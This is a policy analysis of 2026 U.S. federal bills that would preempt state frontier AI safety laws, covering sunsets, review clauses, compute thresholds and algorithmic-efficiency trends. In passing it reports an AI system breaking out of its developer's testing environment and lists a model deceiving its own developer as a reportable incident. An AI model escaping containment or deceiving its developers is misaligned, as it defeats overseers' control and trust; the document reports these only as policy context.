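# Keeping a preemptive federal frontier AI standard up to date

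## How a national standard can become an outdated limit

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress and the states can both regulate most industries, and under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict. Preemption shapes the law of drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and tobacco, and it is now a central dispute in AI policy. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for developers of frontier models, which the federal bills of 2026 define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Some of those bills would replace the state laws with one national rule and bar states from adding to it.

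A preemptive federal standard for frontier AI has to keep pace with a technology that changes within months. If the standard falls behind and Congress does not update it, states cannot fill the gap, because the same statute forbids them to. Legislators have several ways to prevent this, most of them decades old.

### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

*Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides preemption into two general forms. Preemption is express when the words of a federal statute or regulation displace state law, and implied when a court infers it from the structure and purpose of the federal scheme. A court may find implied preemption because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate, because a company cannot obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.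 It may do so even when the federal law contains an express preemption clause.

A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling is one they may not. Suppose Congress requires every frontier developer to test its models once a year for their usefulness in making biological weapons, and Oregon then requires the same test every three months. If the federal standard is a floor, Oregon's law stays in force, and a developer that tests quarterly complies with both laws. If it is a ceiling, Oregon's law is preempted, even though a developer could easily comply with both.

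A few words in a federal statute can determine whether states may set stricter rules. Federal meat-inspection law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules under that phrase even though slaughterhouses could comply with both sets. Under the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, by contrast, a state law that protects consumers better does not count as inconsistent with the federal one.

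Many preemptive statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force. Some clauses preserve whole categories of state regulation. Others provide that complying with the federal rule does not free a company from liability under state law, or that existing remedies, such as suits for damages, continue. These clauses protect state law less than they seem to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the car-safety statute had a savings clause for common-law liability (liability under judge-made law, usually for injury). The Supreme Court agreed that the statute's express ban on state standards did not cover the suit against Honda, but held that the suit was impliedly preempted. Courts can therefore turn what looks like a federal minimum into a maximum on some questions.

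### How a standard goes stale

A standard can miss a risk that its drafters did not consider. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities beyond those of any earlier model. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's Mythos-class Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, objects that export control powers were not designed for frontier AI and that the company got no due process. There was no federal AI standard to become outdated in this case, but the episode illustrates how officials improvise when existing rules don't cover a danger.

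Duties can also fall behind practice. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. Most publish detailed ones, but xAI, according to Bullock, complies with a cursory, general document, and the statute offers no realistic way to demand more. A minimum that the least careful company already meets with a few pages doesn't require any company to do more, however much its competitors improve their practice. The classic American example is the cigarette warning, whose federal wording stayed the same for decades.

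A standard's definitions can also stop fitting the technology. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold even though the rule hasn't changed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) counts precise criteria among the chief problems of any AI agency and expects ordinary rulemaking to lag behind gains in algorithmic efficiency.

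These failures need different fixes. An agency that can change only the compute threshold can update an outdated definition, but it cannot add a neglected risk or strengthen a duty. When a bill's sponsors say it "can be updated", the claim is unclear unless they specify which part.

Court interpretations of preemption can also become outdated. *Obsolescent Preemption*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes courts that extend old interpretations of implied preemption after the surrounding statutes have changed. Its leading example is Brookline, Massachusetts, whose ban on fossil-fuel infrastructure in new construction was blocked under state building-safety laws. An express preemption clause in a frontier AI law could still be read too broadly. In 2023, a Ninth Circuit panel struck down a similar ban in Berkeley, California, under the express preemption clause of a federal energy-conservation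 statute, relying on an interpretation that the article criticizes as too broad.

### What a ceiling adds to the cost

An outdated floor does limited harm because some states will exceed it, others will copy them, and Congress can watch the results. An outdated ceiling prevents this by barring states from going further. The legal scholar William Buzbee makes this argument most fully in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007). He proposes calling a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because one institution decides for everyone at one time. He lists inertia, poor or old information, and capture by the regulated industry as ways any single regulator can go wrong. A floor leaves other actors in place who can notice and respond to these errors, while a ceiling removes them and can freeze regulation.

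A later article, *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* (Buzbee, 2009), explains why the freeze tends to last. Officials gain little from admitting a mistake. Public attention comes in bursts, usually after a crisis. Afterward, budgets shrink and enforcement slackens, while opponents of the rule press for further cuts and weaker enforcement. Buzbee calls this decay "slippage", a term he takes from the environmental lawyer Daniel Farber. If the federal rule is only a floor, states can address risks that it omits. They can also try ideas that might fail, which is useful when nobody yet knows what works and a failure in one state does less harm than a failure in all fifty. Lawsuits add a further check, because an injured person has a reason to sue whether or not regulators are paying attention, and the suit may bring out facts that regulators never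 had.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same complaint about a House draft in June 2026. He told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, that the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling" and keep state lawmakers from addressing emerging harms.

Buzbee's mechanism is plausible, but he concedes that more regulators can produce less regulation, because governments that share a problem may each wait for the others to act. He also concedes that federal agencies are often better staffed and harder for a company to threaten with a move to another state. The larger weakness of his argument is its evidence. Most of his examples of fruitful exchange between states and Washington come from environmental law, which relies on floors, and in 2007 he wrote that the debate over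 ceilings had been largely hypothetical until that year. The Center for Progressive Reform reports in *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Four* that contributors to his book on the subject, from the Federalist Society to the liberal American Constitution Society, nearly all shared his worry about aggressive preemption, but he chose those contributors. The histories of statutes that did set ceilings are a better test of his argument.

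### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere. If California and Texas set different requirements for training, the company cannot sensibly build two models, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. Restraining such outliers is one of the usual reasons for preemption, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that reviewed recent federal practice. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, describes a related argument that states tend to push costs onto their neighbours. Certainty is also valuable, because a company that knows the rule can plan for it.

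This argument is stronger for rules about how developers build models than for rules about what they disclose. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two*, accepts preemption where physical mandates conflict or differing rules destroy economies of scale, but calls such cases rare. Conflicting training requirements might well qualify, but different deadlines for reporting an accident would not, since a company can satisfy both by meeting the earlier one.

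The second reason is expertise. Bullock says federal regulatory capacity is orders of magnitude greater than any state's. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but its statute gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, and the companies pay the auditors. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for an audit. Building that expertise would take years, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

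The gravest risks are also a federal responsibility. An AI system that can break into critical infrastructure is a national-security problem, and Bullock argues that only the federal government can realistically take charge of it. Frazier testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee that the unsettled division of authority between the states and the federal government also makes it less certain that the United States will keep its lead over other countries.

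State laws also become outdated. The Illinois audit requirement will stay the same until the legislature amends it. A patchwork of outdated state laws is not obviously better than one outdated federal law, but if one state fails to update its law, the other forty-nine can still set their own rules.

These are strong reasons for a federal standard but weaker reasons for making it a ceiling. A federal agency would have the same experts and access to intelligence if its rules were a floor that states could exceed. Only the arguments about uniformity and outlier states require stopping states from setting their own rules. Bullock, who argues forcefully for federal capacity, still judged the June draft harmful on balance as written, partly because it might lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely.

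A federal standard may nonetheless be impossible to pass without a ceiling. Vogel (2022), in *The Politics of preemption*, studied vehicle emissions, appliance efficiency, chemical safety and the labelling of genetically modified food. In all four, states regulated first, over business opposition. The affected firms, facing many different state rules, then came to support stronger federal standards to stop individual states from going further. If that pattern holds for AI, refusing any ceiling could mean getting no federal law. So the practical problem is how to accept a ceiling and keep it current.

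### Four devices and their default outcomes

**Agency power to revise.** Congress can let an agency change a threshold, a definition or a duty by regulation, without a new statute. The agency proposes a change, takes public comment, gives reasons and defends the result in court. If it does nothing, the old rule stays in force. The agency's power and duty to revise depend on the statute's wording, including whether the agency "may" or "shall" act, which parts of the standard it may change, and whether it has one-way authority, meaning it can move a threshold in only one direction. Vague grants of power are risky because courts have lately been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

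Under **required periodic review**, the law requires an agency to re-examine the standard on a schedule, say every two years. It may or may not also require the agency to change anything. If it requires only a review, the agency can study a threshold, recommend a new one to Congress in a report, and have met all the statute's requirements. The old rule again stays in place unless the law attaches some consequence to missing the date or ignoring the findings.

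**Preemption that expires or lapses.** A sunset ends the bar on state law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Action-dependent preemption starts the bar only once an agency issues a rule, or lifts it if the agency misses a deadline. Under either approach, states can regulate if the federal government fails to act. If the express bar expires but the federal duties continue, a company could still argue that those duties preempt state law by implication, so Congress would be wise to address this in the statute.

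**Reopening after incidents.** A reopener requires a rule to be reconsidered when a stated event occurs, such as an accident above a certain number of deaths, so the review is based on evidence rather than a fixed schedule. But someone has to define the event, someone has to declare that it has happened, and the review happens only after the harm. It may also leave the rule unchanged.

The default outcome, meaning the law that applies if a deadline passes and nobody acts, matters more than the length of the interval between reviews or their quality, because Congress fails to act on most things. Under a permanent ceiling, anyone who thinks the standard is outdated must win over the House, the Senate and ordinarily the president, while its defenders need only one of the three to refuse. Under a sunset, the companies that want uniformity must instead win the majorities to renew the standard.

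Vogel's cases suggest why that reversal could affect the content of the law. In them, firms supported stronger federal rules because state rules were multiplying. A federal ceiling removes that pressure when it takes effect, but the pressure returns on a set date if the ceiling is written to expire. Hills, quoted by Adkins and colleagues, argues more broadly that state regulation is valuable, whether or not the states regulate well, because it makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator.

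An expiry date has drawbacks. Companies must plan around a rule that may lapse, and Congress may renew it in a hurry without reconsidering its substance. The effects also depend on which provisions expire. Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* that the June 2026 House draft would end the federal transparency and audit duties after three years, along with the bar on state law. If Congress did not act, there would then be no federal standard, so both safety advocates and companies would have something to lose.

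### Three tests for the older statutes

Congress has used versions of these devices for cigarettes, railways, chemicals, credit reports and much else. Three tests make the cases comparable.

*Did the device operate on time?* If a review due in year three arrives in year nine, the ceiling goes unexamined for six years longer than planned, whatever the review concludes.

One test of a device for keeping a standard current, such as a review clause, is whether the substance of the standard changed, because an agency can meet every deadline and alter nothing. Sometimes the standard was still sound, so an unchanged rule counts against the device only where there is evidence that the rule had become outdated. It is also a mistake to credit a review clause with a reform that Congress would have passed anyway after a scandal.

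*Could states act in the meantime?* Acting here means passing binding law that a state can enforce against a company while the federal rule awaits revision. Preempted states can always object. LeClercq (2025) describes state bills that signal resistance, recruit other states and present Congress with a united position, as in the campaign to change federally mandated daylight-saving time. Such bills may hasten a federal revision, but they don't protect anyone before it arrives.

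## What the 2026 federal AI bills say about revising themselves

Two House texts from 2026 set out a national frontier AI standard in full statutory language, and they take nearly opposite approaches to keeping it up to date. Under the June version, the bar on state law and the federal duties would both end after three years. The July version has a narrower bar with no end date and relies on a Commerce Department official to keep the federal rules current.

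Both bills come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 269 pages, by Roll Call's count. It covered schools, jobs and research as well as frontier AI. After seven weeks of comments, they rewrote the frontier AI provisions and introduced them separately in the House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

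### The June draft: everything ends after three years

Section 121 of the June draft forbids any state or city to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. The ban ends three years after enactment unless Congress reauthorizes it.

The duties on companies end on the same day as the ban. Section 111 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets rules for transparency and incident reports, and section 112 requires outside audits. Commerce's power to write rules under section 111 also ends that day, except for clerical corrections, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency meant to run the system. About the only frontier provision to survive would be a protection for whistleblowers who report violations of federal AI law, though most of the law it covers would have expired.

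The scheme would preempt state regulation for its full three years, but companies would be under the main federal duties for only about two, because the first frameworks and audits come due after the first year.

Each section has its own expiry clause, and the draft doesn't link them. Congress could therefore renew section 121 alone, which would keep state laws preempted and leave companies with no federal duties. A sentence making preemption depend on sections 111 and 112 would prevent this. If Congress renewed nothing, the California, New York and Illinois laws would presumably become enforceable again, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

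During the three years, Commerce could set and update by regulation the "minimum quality" of company reports and the thresholds and methods that companies use to assess catastrophic risk. It could then demand more of a developer that publishes a thin framework, without going back to Congress.

The Center could not change who the law covers. Its director could only advise Congress, in a yearly report starting January 1, 2028, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The report would also identify gaps in the Center's legal powers. Had the draft become law on December 31, 2026, Congress would have received the first report after one year and the second with one year left. That timing is sensible for a renewal debate, though Congress could ignore both reports. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison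 of the draft with the state laws, notes that California's law has a similar yearly review.

The three-year term was already a concession compared with the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. That moratorium began at ten years and shrank to five in a compromise, before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. It was also far broader, since it would have stopped states from limiting AI models and systems in general, while the June draft covered only laws aimed at development.

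### Could a three-year ban last indefinitely?

Bullock thinks the June draft could keep a 2026 framework in place indefinitely, even though the draft has an expiry date. He says California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as foundations for later ones. As models improve and the dangers become harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that no legislature would have passed in 2026. The draft would block those laws, and he doubts that a stronger federal law would replace them, because states have found it so much easier than Congress to legislate on AI.

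This makes a good case that the draft would freeze policy for three years. For the freeze to last "indefinitely", Congress would also have to renew the ban without improving the standard. Bullock doesn't describe that step, but it is easy to imagine. As the expiration date approached, companies would want to keep uniform rules, safety advocates would fear losing the audits, and the Center would be about to close. A short bill changing "3 years" to "6 years" would solve everyone's immediate problem. Making the duties expire along with the ban could force a new debate, but it also gives critics of the old text a reason to vote to extend it.

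However, the 99 to 1 vote suggests that defenders of state law can win in the Senate when senators vote directly on the question. Nobody can say now which pressure would prevail in 2029 or 2030. But even three years is a long time in this field. According to Bullock, Trahan came to support the draft because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, and Anthropic had announced Mythos only two months before the draft appeared.

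Bullock objected even more to the ban's breadth. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent for it. He expects them to look at what a state law does in practice, not how the legislature labels it. On that reading, the ban would reach well beyond the three frontier safety laws. It would also cover parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, for example, and perhaps state rules on chatbots for children that a company can meet only by changing how it trains the model. But the Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on the three frontier laws and calls the effect on other laws uncertain, because many state laws don't separate development from deployment.

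He also said he would call the ban "a very reasonable compromise" if it removed only state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and if federal rules on the same subjects replaced them. The July bill comes close to that.

### The FRONTIER Act: regular reviews, no end date

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who is in charge of the standard. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending have the heaviest duties and must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to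 judge whether their precautions are good enough.

Two clauses of the bill require regular review. The first requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, then review them at least once a year and update them "as the Under Secretary determines to be necessary or appropriate". The second covers the thresholds of computation, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law applies to. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether to raise these thresholds (the bill gives no power to lower them) and publish the decision with reasons.

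The power over frameworks is useful because it could end the practice of complying with a few vague pages. But both clauses require only a review and leave any change to the Under Secretary's judgment. A court could probably order an overdue review, but it would have little basis for ordering a different rule. Unlike the review of thresholds, the yearly review doesn't have to be published, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether it had happened. Much would depend on who was Under Secretary. Commenting on the June draft, Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and the July bill leaves the same department in charge.

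Large parts of the standard are not subject to any review. The bill itself defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Under Secretary cannot add to those kinds of incident, change what counts as a critical safety incident, or change how fast a company must report one.

The sponsors' revisions show how quickly such provisions can need updating. Between June and July, they added cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone build. They also added a model's deception of its own developer to the list of reportable incidents, as the state laws already did, and cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. Two members of Congress made these changes in seven weeks, but once the bill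 became law, any such change would require an act of Congress.

The July bill also doesn't require anyone to tell Congress when such a change is due. It drops the June draft's yearly recommendations on definitions and missing powers. Instead, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly summary of incidents, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on the market for outside assessors. The bill also drops the general power to write whatever regulations section 111 needed, and the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the new rulemaking authority "narrow".

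Some supporters expect the outside assessors to do the updating. In the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that these organizations make the framework adaptive in a way that fixed rules could not. The text partly supports this. To get a license, an assessor must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in model development. If technology makes those methods obsolete, the Under Secretary must revoke the license. Assessors also apply a test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, that contains no number or technique that could go out of date.

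This may be the bill's best protection against becoming outdated, and it attracts less attention than the review clauses. But it covers only the very largest developers. A smaller company with a dangerous model would be audited yearly on whether it followed its own framework, and no outsider would have to judge whether the framework was adequate.

The bill also leaves unclear what happens after an assessor's unfavorable report. The developer must respond and say what it has done or intends to do. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or misrepresenting something important in the required follow-up report to the Under Secretary, but none for having inadequate precautions. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules could close this gap. Bullock raised the same problem with the June draft and asked for a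 clear power in the statute.

### The state laws that section 9 bars

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act prevents states and their subdivisions from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure, to a state, the public or anyone else, of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, of its tests for such risk, and of a model's capabilities or training where these bear on such risk;
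- audits, certification or other assessment by outsiders of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, including any duty to give them access to models or data;
- reports to a government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on its potential to cause catastrophic harm.

The section has no expiry clause, and neither does any other part of the bill. The bar would last until Congress repealed it.

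The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The statutory text doesn't name them, and the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers them, which one more sentence in the bill would settle. A state could argue that a duty it imposed in 2025 isn't new, or that a state duty identical to the federal one adds nothing new and may stand. But the bill bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to reach existing statutes, and a judge who consulted the summary would agree.

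Section 9 leaves four kinds of state law in force. States keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and laws protecting minors from harms arising from AI use. They may regulate those who use or deploy AI systems, provided they impose no duties on developers over how models are built and released. They may also set rules for their own purchases and use of AI. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, such as suits for damages. The July text does not, so an injured person would have to rely on the exception for generally applicable laws. That exception probably covers ordinary negligence suits, but the *Geier* decision on car safety gives plaintiffs reason to want express protection.

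Some demanding state laws also appear to fall outside the three areas. Suppose Oregon required developers to test their models every three months for usefulness in making biological weapons. The June draft would have barred that law, because its definition of development included evaluating a model before release. Section 9 covers disclosure of the results and testing by an outsider, but it does not obviously cover a requirement only that the company run the test, or a state ban on releasing a model that fails. Oddly, the express bar would stop states from requiring a report on catastrophic risk but might let them prohibit the risk itself. Companies would argue, perhaps successfully, that such laws obstruct the federal scheme and are therefore impliedly preempted.

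Elsewhere, the bar is wider than the federal duties. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including companies far too small for the federal rules to cover. Most of its wording concerns catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models, and this narrows its effect. The clause on incident reports has no such limit and refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state law requiring the makers of medical AI to report injuries to patients could fall within that wording, although the clause's heading refers to frontier AI and a court might interpret the clause more narrowly.

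The bar on state laws also takes effect on enactment, before most of what is meant to replace them. Reports on new models would be due at once, but safety frameworks and compliance audits would not be due for a year. The rules for licensing outside assessors have a 180-day deadline, and the largest developers would have to hire an assessor one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If everything went on time, assessments might begin about eighteen months after enactment.

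The table sets the two texts against the four devices, with action-dependent preemption in a row of its own.

| Device | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency power to revise | Commerce may write rules on reports and risk assessment for three years, but may not change definitions | Under Secretary may update framework requirements and raise coverage thresholds |
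| Required periodic review | Yearly recommendations to Congress on definitions, from January 2028 | Yearly for framework requirements, every two years for thresholds |
| Expiry of the bar on state law | After three years, along with the federal duties | None |
| Bar depends on agency action | No | No |
| Incident reopens the standard | No | No |

### Narrower but permanent

Two opponents of the June draft, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, had called it a ceiling. Haworth told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer-protection laws "for nothing in return".

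The sponsors responded by narrowing the bar on state laws. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* says the new version covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and leaves child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement to the states. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft for reaching too far, now backs the bill. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wants its flaws fixed. Trahan's office chose which endorsements to publish, but these two are informative because they came from earlier critics. Both critics seem to have cared more about how much state law the bar covered than about how long it would last.

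Carson was more critical in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He credited the sponsors with addressing some concerns but objected that the lack of a sunset meant "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". Taken literally, that is an overstatement, since section 9 leaves most state AI laws in place. He also warned that drafting problems could extend preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers, and the wording on incident reports supports that concern.

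His point about time is the stronger one, and the sponsors' reply doesn't answer it. They matched the bar on state laws to the subjects the federal framework covers, and the match might be close on the day of enactment. But the bar depends on a state law's subject, however weak or outdated the federal rules are. If the Under Secretary issued weak framework requirements in 2027 and left them alone until 2035, section 9 would still block a better California law on the same subject. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that Congress must ensure the regulatory framework "keeps pace" with AI. Under his bill, that depends mainly on the Under Secretary and the licensed assessors.

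The states' one remaining role would be through their attorneys general, who could receive company reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. They could sue a company for breaking an outdated rule, but state legislatures could not replace that rule in the three areas.

### Proposals for lapse clauses and reopeners

Neither House text makes preemption depend on whether the agency has done its work. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill in the collection from Trahan's office but asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". Carson's complaint about timing supports the same change. He expects the market for outside assessors to take years to set up, while the bar on state law would apply from the first day.

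AVERI's proposal would deal only with the gap at the start. Once the federal rules existed, the bar would apply in full and stay in force however old they became. To guard against outdated rules, a clause would have to lift the bar later, for instance if the Under Secretary missed a required review. The FRONTIER Act already contains dates that could serve as triggers. The decision on thresholds, due every two years, would work best because the Under Secretary must publish it, so anyone could see if it was late. The yearly review of framework requirements could serve as a trigger only if the Under Secretary had to publish that too. A trigger based on dates would still leave the bar in place if the agency reviewed its rules on time but never improved them.

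Neither text has an incident reopener either, although the July bill would collect the information needed for one. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary would have to review every report. After a serious incident, the government could order a fresh assessment of a very large developer or, if the danger were imminent, restrict a model. Those powers deal with the company involved, but nothing would require the Under Secretary to consider whether the incident had exposed a fault in the rules that other companies also follow.

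Lori Trahan's office nonetheless used an incident to promote the bill. Its announcement included a statement about an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. A modest reopener could require the Under Secretary to decide within a few months of such an event whether the framework requirements need to change, and to publish that decision.

### The Senate talks and the end of the Congress

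In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Its reported terms would give AI developers a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which recounts Reuters reporting from September. The senators had not published any text then, so how long the override would last was unknown.

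A duty of care could stay current longer than a list of required documents, because what counts as reasonable care rises as the industry learns. But companies would be less certain what the law requires, and courts or regulators would have to keep interpreting it. Whether the duty stays current also depends on who may sue, because if only a federal agency could enforce it, a passive agency could let it weaken.

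By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two sides had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Other proposals were competing for attention, including a draft bill that Anthropic circulated and an outline called the SAFE AI Act.

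In June, Trahan told reporters that something needed to happen this year, Bloomberg Government reported in *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). On November 19 she proposed revisions that would make the FRONTIER Act a floor, which states could exceed. That would answer Carson more fully than an expiry date could. If the Under Secretary let the framework requirements become outdated, California could pass stricter ones the same year, without waiting for a sunset or for Congress. How well the floor would protect stricter state laws from implied preemption depends on its wording.

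It would also give up much of what preemption was meant to achieve. Obernolte has long argued for a single national rule, and in the June draft he accepted federal duties on developers in exchange for Trahan accepting limits on the states. H.R. 9925 as introduced still contains section 9. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to decide whether to reintroduce it with a ceiling or a floor.

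## Who may change the compute threshold, and in which direction

A compute threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual rule of thumb for estimating that number is to multiply the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, which is the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Compute is only a proxy for capability, but a company can use it to tell whether the law will apply before paying for training.

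A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Growing budgets push more models over it, which is a reason to raise it, and better methods let equally capable models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered.

### Why the line drifts

Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

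Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the training compute of the largest existing model. A rule for models trained with at least a tenth of that compute would cover about 15 models a year, a number that stays roughly stable in the forecast. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but the threshold would rise with the largest model's compute even if models far below it had become dangerous.

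Better algorithms, cleaner data and distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, let developers reach the same ability with less training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the training computation. Developers can also get more ability from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. Those figures are illustrative rather than experimental. None of the three threshold regimes surveyed in the paper counts the computation a model uses when answering questions.

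The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention the computation behind a teacher model, so the Act doesn't count it either. The definition does add any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the original training run, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The drafters evidently knew about distillation, because an emergency order under section 8 against a model would also apply to later models trained largely on that model's outputs.

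### How fast the requirement falls

Most estimates have the computation needed for a fixed ability falling several-fold a year, but they differ enormously. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and assumed a simple relation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is capability, F is the number of training operations, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because each generation applied one training recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the number of operations needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold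 yearly fall, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year.

Assuming that the compute requirement falls threefold a year is fairly cautious. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses that figure, taken from Epoch AI's dashboard. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about the same rate from the falling cost of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. An older estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models, is that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year.

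If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 takes 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2029. The requirement drops below 10^25 after a little more than two years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Operations needed in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Epoch AI, from one study's scaling experiments | 9.0 × 10^24 |
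| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. The paper fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, but that is also hard to believe over long periods. It would imply a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better data might explain much of that gain.

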